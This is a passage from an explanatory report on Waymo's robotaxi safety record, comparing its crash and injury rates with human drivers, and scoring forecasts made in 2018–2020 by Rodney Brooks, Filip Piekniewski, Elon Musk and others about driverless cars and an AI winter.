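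Other failures involved ordinary situations. The December 2025 recall followed cases in which Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses, which American learner drivers are taught not to do. A recall like this usually means a software update to the whole fleet. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that expansion kept bringing the cars into situations they were not prepared for.

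*WOD-E2E* (2025) reports that Waymo engineers searched 6.4 million miles of driving records for rare and difficult scenes and found them in 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total. At that rate, Waymo's cars in California would have driven about 36,000 such miles in a single quarter, or about 400 a day, even though any one car would seldom meet them.

### How often the cars crash

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are difficult to compare because their crashes are reported differently. Robotaxi companies have had to report even slight contact to the federal government, while human drivers often do not report real crashes to the police. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways.

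Waymo's own researchers published the main peer-reviewed studies of its cars' safety. In one, Waymo's cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human benchmarks over 7.1 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

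Insurance claims avoid much of the reporting problem, because an injured person has a reason to file a claim whether a person or a computer was driving. A comparison over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The reductions were 86% and 90% in a comparison with recent cars that had modern driver assistance.

Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check. Their institute is funded by insurers and not by Waymo. They read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged, for each one, whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, or all three discussed the case. They kept 64 crashes from about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, and compared them with police records for the same cities, leaving out freeways:

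Waymo: 1.28 crashes per million miles
Human drivers: 4.06 crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two crashes.

The result depends on the researchers' judgment that 308 other driverless incidents were too minor to report. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. It would have reached that number only if the researchers had misjudged 139 of those incidents, or 45%.

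| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's earlier journal study | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with injuries |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | 68% fewer reportable crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo's June 2026 update | More than 220 million | 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with any injury |

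By September Waymo put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

The injury figures somewhat overstate how safely the cars drive, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis had no one on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect using federal reports from all robotaxi companies. People were injured in 65.6% of comparable human crashes and 28.1% of driverless crashes, but the driverless figure rose to 43.8% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference between the human and driverless rates. Fewer injuries are still a benefit to the public, but Teoh and colleagues noted that the benefit would shrink if robotaxis added traffic.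 The empty miles in California suggest that they do.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind about 40% less often per mile than human drivers. That estimate is uncertain, but it doesn't support the common suspicion that cautious robotaxis make other people crash into them. Jang found that in rear-end crashes serious enough to compare, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front only about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit them. This ratio alone could mean that driverless cars brake too abruptly, but Teoh's estimate gives no sign that they are hit more often.

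The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a sober, attentive person. The areas compared also differ. In San Francisco, Waymo drove mainly within the city, while the human figures covered the wider region, including Oakland. Waymo's results also don't measure the safety of Tesla's cars.

Deaths are too rare for any of these studies to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues examined, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 1.1 fatal crashes. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have none about a third of the time.

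Waymo has since driven almost exactly 275 million miles, the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

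### The 2018 critique, eight years on

Piekniewski doubted in 2018 that "a single person on Earth" still believed end-to-end driving could work. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have since built their businesses on it, and Waymo trains its main model that way, so he was wrong to write it off. His explanation of why the early versions failed has held up better. He had argued that a network learns too little from a steering angle and should have to predict much more about the world. EMMA planned better when it also learned to find objects and lanes, and Waymo's model predicts the movements of everyone around the car. The newer systems work partly because engineers fixed the problem he described.

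His claim that Waymo could deploy "remote controlled" cars without proving anything about autonomy has proved wrong. Waymo has too few remote staff to drive its fleet, and its cars have a better crash record than human drivers over more miles than any demonstration could cover.

He may still be right that the service loses money. Alphabet has reported Waymo's results together with those of several other ventures, and the group lost $4.4 billion in 2024. Investors put $16 billion into Waymo in 2026, but they did so for what it might earn later. Waymo saves the driver's wage but has to pay for expensive sensors, mapping, remote staff and almost as many miles without passengers as with them. If those costs stay high, driverless taxis could be safe and popular without ever repaying what companies spent on them.

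The doubts about perception were partly justified. Learned perception, which Piekniewski and Gary Marcus feared was fragile, has proved reliable enough for robotaxis to carry hundreds of thousands of passengers a week through busy cities. But Waymo gets that reliability by combining neural networks with lidar, radar and maps, and says cameras alone are not enough. Tesla's record is the test of whether a network can drive safely from camera images alone, but there is not yet enough public data to judge it.

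## How the forecasts of 2018–2020 came out

The sceptics were right that driverless cars would be late but wrong that deep learning had stopped improving. No AI winter had come by December 2026. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked 20 optimistic forecasts about driverless cars by industry executives, and none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. Brooks also made the most careful predictions of the period, giving each a date, and has scored them himself every January since. Most of his driving predictions have held up, but readers dispute how he scored one of the most important.

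### Why a forecast needs a date and a probability

A prediction of an AI winter can't be proved wrong if it gives no date. Filip Piekniewski wrote in May 2018 that the collapse would come "perhaps sooner rather than later". Eight years later it had not come, but his prediction could still come true.

A forecast also needs a probability, because "likely" can mean 55% to one reader and 95% to another. With a date, a clear test and a probability, anyone can work out a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

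Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two people in 2018 had put the chance of a winter by the end of 2025 at 70% and 10%, and had agreed that a winter meant private AI investment falling to half its previous peak. The largest fall was 28%, so the outcome is 0 and they score 0.49 (0.7²) and 0.01 (0.1²). If the winter had come, they would have scored 0.09 and 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

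A single Brier score is weak evidence of skill, since a sensible forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. Paul Christiano gave a 60% chance of self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023, which scored 0.36. A forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, though he later judged that 10% was about as bad an estimate as 60%. Brier scores are informative when averaged over many forecasts, and none of the sceptics made enough forecasts with probabilities to do this.

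### The forecasts and their outcomes

The table therefore uses words instead of scores. "No delay" marks forecasts that the cars would arrive soon.

| Author | Date | Claim | Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | January 2018 | Stall | Deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" | No wall in the following years, but he hedged |
| Marcus | January 2018 | Winter | AI could suffer a sharp downturn if driverless cars disappoint | The cars disappointed and AI funding grew |
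| Piekniewski | May 2018 | Stall | More computing power brings little improvement | Wrong by 2020 |
| Piekniewski | May 2018 | Winter | AI collapses, at no stated date | No winter, and no date to score |
| Piekniewski | June 2018 | Winter | Each death caused by a self-driving car halves the number of venture capitalists willing to invest in AI | Wrong or untested, depending on which deaths count |
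| Piekniewski | June 2018 | Delay | Google pays for Waymo for ten more years, unless a car kills someone | Waymo still running after eight years |
| Brooks | 2019 | Delay | No Tesla robotaxis at the end of 2020 | Right |
| Seltz-Axmacher | March 2020 | Delay | Self-driving companies lose momentum over two years | Roughly right, though the slump was clearest in late 2022 |
| Seltz-Axmacher | March 2020 | Winter, for driving only | A few years of almost no investment follow | Wrong |
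| Seltz-Axmacher | March 2020 | Delay | Somebody makes another unmanned highway run in five years | Happened in under two |
| The Economist | June 2020 | Winter | An "autumnal breeze", without a full winter | Right about the winter; the breeze is too vague to test |
| The Economist | June 2020 | Stall | A lack of real understanding limits how useful chatbots can be | Wrong |
| Ford | 2016 | No delay | A Level 4 ride-sharing vehicle in 2021 | Wrong |
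| General Motors | 2017 | No delay | Robotaxi fleets in several cities in 2019 | Wrong |
| Waymo | 2018 | No delay | A public service that year, with no driver required | Almost two years late |
| Musk | April 2019 | No delay | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Wrong; there were none |
| Urmson | April 2019 | Some delay | Small driverless deployments within five years | Right |

Piekniewski's rule about deaths may have been a joke, but whether it held depends on which cars it covers. If it includes cars with driver-assistance systems, there have been many deaths since 2018, and ten halvings would have left about one investor in a thousand. If it covers only cars with no driver, it has hardly been tested. Elaine Herzberg died before he wrote it, and the empty Waymo involved in the fatal San Francisco crash of January 2025 was not to blame. That crash also did not settle his forecast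 about Waymo, which runs until 2028. Outside investors now help Google's parent company fund Waymo.

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, the trucking founder, gave his forecasts an order and rough dates, which makes them easier to check. He correctly predicted a slump but overestimated its depth. Self-driving companies still raised $1.3 billion in 2022, and Waymo alone raised $5.6 billion in 2024, as Brooks noted in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025). The next unmanned highway run came in December 2021, when Seltz-Axmacher's rival TuSimple sent a truck about 80 miles through Arizona.

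The Economist was right to reject a full winter. If the "breeze" it described was the fall in investment in 2022 and 2023, that fall came after investment had roughly doubled in a year.

### The optimists and the Tesla wager

Brooks copied his list of executives' forecasts from a website in March 2017. It includes forecasts of fully autonomous cars from Audi by 2017 and from Jaguar Land Rover by 2024. The list had 21 entries in his 2021 scorecard, 23 in 2022 and 20 in 2026, but he has never found one that came true, even late. His definition of driverless is strict, but that hardly affects the result for most carmakers, because they have no robotaxi service at all.

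The most accurate forecasters were insiders with modest expectations. Chris Urmson expected small deployments within five years, which happened. In another interview, though, he expected tens of thousands of vehicles by then, and there were far fewer.

Elon Musk promised that there would be a million robotaxis in 2020, at fares well below those of Uber and Lyft. This was the clearest test of the period because it had a fixed date and a number that anyone could check. Brooks (2020) recorded that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee had agreed on Twitter to eat every such car on the road at the end of 2020. Both men expected there to be none, and nobody took the other side of the bet.

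No Tesla robotaxis were in service by the end of 2020. *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) reports that Brooks and Lee had both had "complete confidence" that there would be none. That implies a probability near 100% and a Brier score near 0. Musk had said "next year for sure", which implies a score near 1, the worst possible value. The forecasts were so far apart that a thousand Tesla robotaxis would have made both wrong.

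Musk later promised Level 5 driving in 2020 and then full autonomy in 2021. By January 2025, Brooks counted eleven years in a row that Musk had promised full autonomy for the next year. Tesla gave its first rides without an employee in the car in January 2026, five years after the wager ended.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. "Not before" a year means that the event will not happen earlier than that year, and "by" a year means that it will have happened by then. These are all his predictions about driverless cars on the road, with his verdicts and the years in which he gave them.

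| Event | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for cars in driverless mode | Not before 2021 | Correct (2021), then too optimistic (2022) |
| A lane like this where cars communicate and drive faster and closer together | Not before 2024 | Correct (2024) |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2022 | Correct (2022) |
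| Such services over wider areas in 10 major US cities, with the cars also used with drivers | Not before 2025 | Correct (2025) |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early (mid-2026) |
| Driverless package delivery in a small part of a major US city | Not before 2023 | Correct (2023) |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | Not before 2023 | Correct (2023) |
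| A driverless taxi service in a major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point, even in a limited area | Not before 2032 | "Hemming and hawing" (2025) |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | Not before 2035 | Open |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | First date correct, called early (mid-2026); second open |
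| Most US cities do this in most of their downtown | Not before 2045 | Open |
| A car in a crash applies a rule for choosing whom to harm | Not before 2050 | Open |

His tables from 2022 onward give 2021 as the date for the first taxi service. This looks like a copying error, but his verdict would be the same with either year.

The record is impressive, but "not before" predictions are easy to get right because they fail only if something happens early. A forecaster who put every date a century away would almost never miss. Brooks (2022) acknowledged part of this problem in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, where he admitted that nobody was working on the special freeway lanes or the self-parking garages and asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that they would not arrive. Only one of his driving predictions, the city ban, gave a date by which something would happen, and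 in mid-2026 he thought that date was "in grave danger".

He made fewer predictions about deep learning. The last two rows concern AI more broadly, but they bear on language models.

| Event | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Academics start complaining about the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Correct (2019) |
| The technical press reports those limits | By 2018 | Correct (2019) |
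| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Correct (2021) |
| Venture capitalists realise that a good investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning" | Not before 2021 | Too pessimistic (2021) |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Not before 2023, but by 2027 | Correct (2024) |
| The press and researchers stop treating the Turing test and Asimov's laws of robotics as measures of progress | Not before 2022 | Correct (2024) |
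| A conversational program that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repetition | Laboratory version not before 2023, in use by 2025 | Too optimistic (2026) |

The first of these was already true when Brooks wrote it, so it was not a forecast. He graded the third generously, since his main evidence, The Economist's article on the limits of AI, described the technology as oversold but did not declare its era over. The first three concern what people would say about deep learning, so getting them right does not show that it had stalled.

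In his yearly summaries, Brooks worried more about having been too optimistic than too pessimistic. In January 2020 he thought he had perhaps believed too much of the hype. He repeated that worry a year later, although he also marked one prediction, about venture capitalists, as too pessimistic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) counted 14 correct predictions across cars, AI and space, one too pessimistic and one too optimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall.

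### The dispute over Waymo's remote staff

Brooks's prediction for 2032 is the hardest to judge. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, eight years early by his count. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what companies promised but still depend on people out of sight, and did not mark himself wrong.

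When Brooks published his 2026 scorecard, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, accused him of "rules lawyering", or bending the definitions to make his predictions come true. The commenter pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. Another replied that the companies were the ones bending definitions, because remote help does not count as a disengagement. A third thought that Brooks had always meant Level 5, but Brooks says that people in 2018 implicitly meant Level 4.

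His original wording does not mention remote help. A year later, before any service could have met the test, he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". The timing is some defence against the charge, but the San Francisco service would have passed even with this condition, because Waymo's staff advise the cars and do not drive them. In 2021 he went further and objected to remote staff who could do as little as tell a car to stop or give it a point to drive to.

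He also seems to have overestimated how often the cars need help. He cited reports of an intervention every one to two miles in 2025, and every few miles in 2026. California's latest count may leave out some kinds of help, but it is far lower, at one per 206 miles.

Brooks has a stronger objection, because he predicted a service that would pick people up and drop them off anywhere. After two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he complained that the car chose where to collect him and rarely stopped right at his house. But the service does most of what he described, so the fairest judgment is that he was too pessimistic by several years.

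In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxed his rule for a different prediction by counting services with remote help towards the 50 cities, but still called that prediction correct 18 months early. He assumed that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and would then have to grow fivefold in a year. It had reached 14 by September, so it would need to grow about three and a half times in 2027 to reach 50. His early call is very likely to be right. But if he accepted remote help in San Francisco too, his prediction for 2032 would hold only because of the awkward drop-off points.

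### Whether language models were the next big thing

In January 2024, Brooks identified large language models as the next big thing "beyond deep learning" and judged his prediction of it fully correct. The models became famous in 2023, the earliest year in his forecast. He had also said that the key idea would turn out to have been published already, and the transformer paper had appeared in June 2017.

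But language models are a form of deep learning. In January 2022 Brooks listed transformers among the candidates and complained that all the candidates derived from deep learning. If the field produced nothing else, he wrote, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". A year later he thought the winner might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic AI, and that language models "may find a niche". New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes a scorecard passage, written after he had settled on language models, that still described the prediction as being about something beyond deep learning.

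A 2018 exchange supports a more generous reading of Brooks's forecast. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented on the original post that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks agreed, and said he expected the hype around it to burst and a "new poster child" for AI to take its place. Language models did become the new poster child, so by that test he was right about when the fashion in AI would change, but not about a new technique replacing deep learning.

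He did worse when he judged language models directly. In January 2021 he wrote that GPT-3's random output "will not let it be part of any serious product". Less than two years later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, built on a successor to GPT-3.

### What the forecasters say now

In January 2020 Brooks feared that the bursting of the self-driving bubble could damage AI research, as earlier bubbles had. In January 2024 he warned of another AI winter and told readers to "Get your thick coats now", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). He gave no probability, so his warning has the same flaw as Piekniewski's. Private investment in AI grew by 45% in 2024 and more than doubled in 2025.

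By January 2026 he was calling the current excitement the craziest he had seen in 50 years in the field, and he doubted that the next decade's results would repay the money going into AI and robotics. He also praised the rapid improvement of coding assistants as real progress in a narrow field. He now expects the main advances to come from systems that constrain language models and check their output, and he thinks more training will not necessarily help.

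He predicts that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether robotaxis succeed in the United States by 2036, and that profits will depend mainly on how often humans have to intervene. A Hacker News commenter thought the price and upkeep of the vehicles would matter more. Waymo seems to need few remote staff in California, which supports the commenter's view.

Brooks made a bolder forecast in January 2025. He thought that unless Waymo expanded fast enough within two years and had profitability in sight, the large-scale use of remotely assisted cars would be "dead for at least a decade or two". That deadline is a month away. Waymo has expanded quickly and raised money easily, but outsiders still can't tell whether a profit is in sight.

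Piekniewski and Gary Marcus had also kept their main conclusions when they returned to the subject, in 2021 and 2023.
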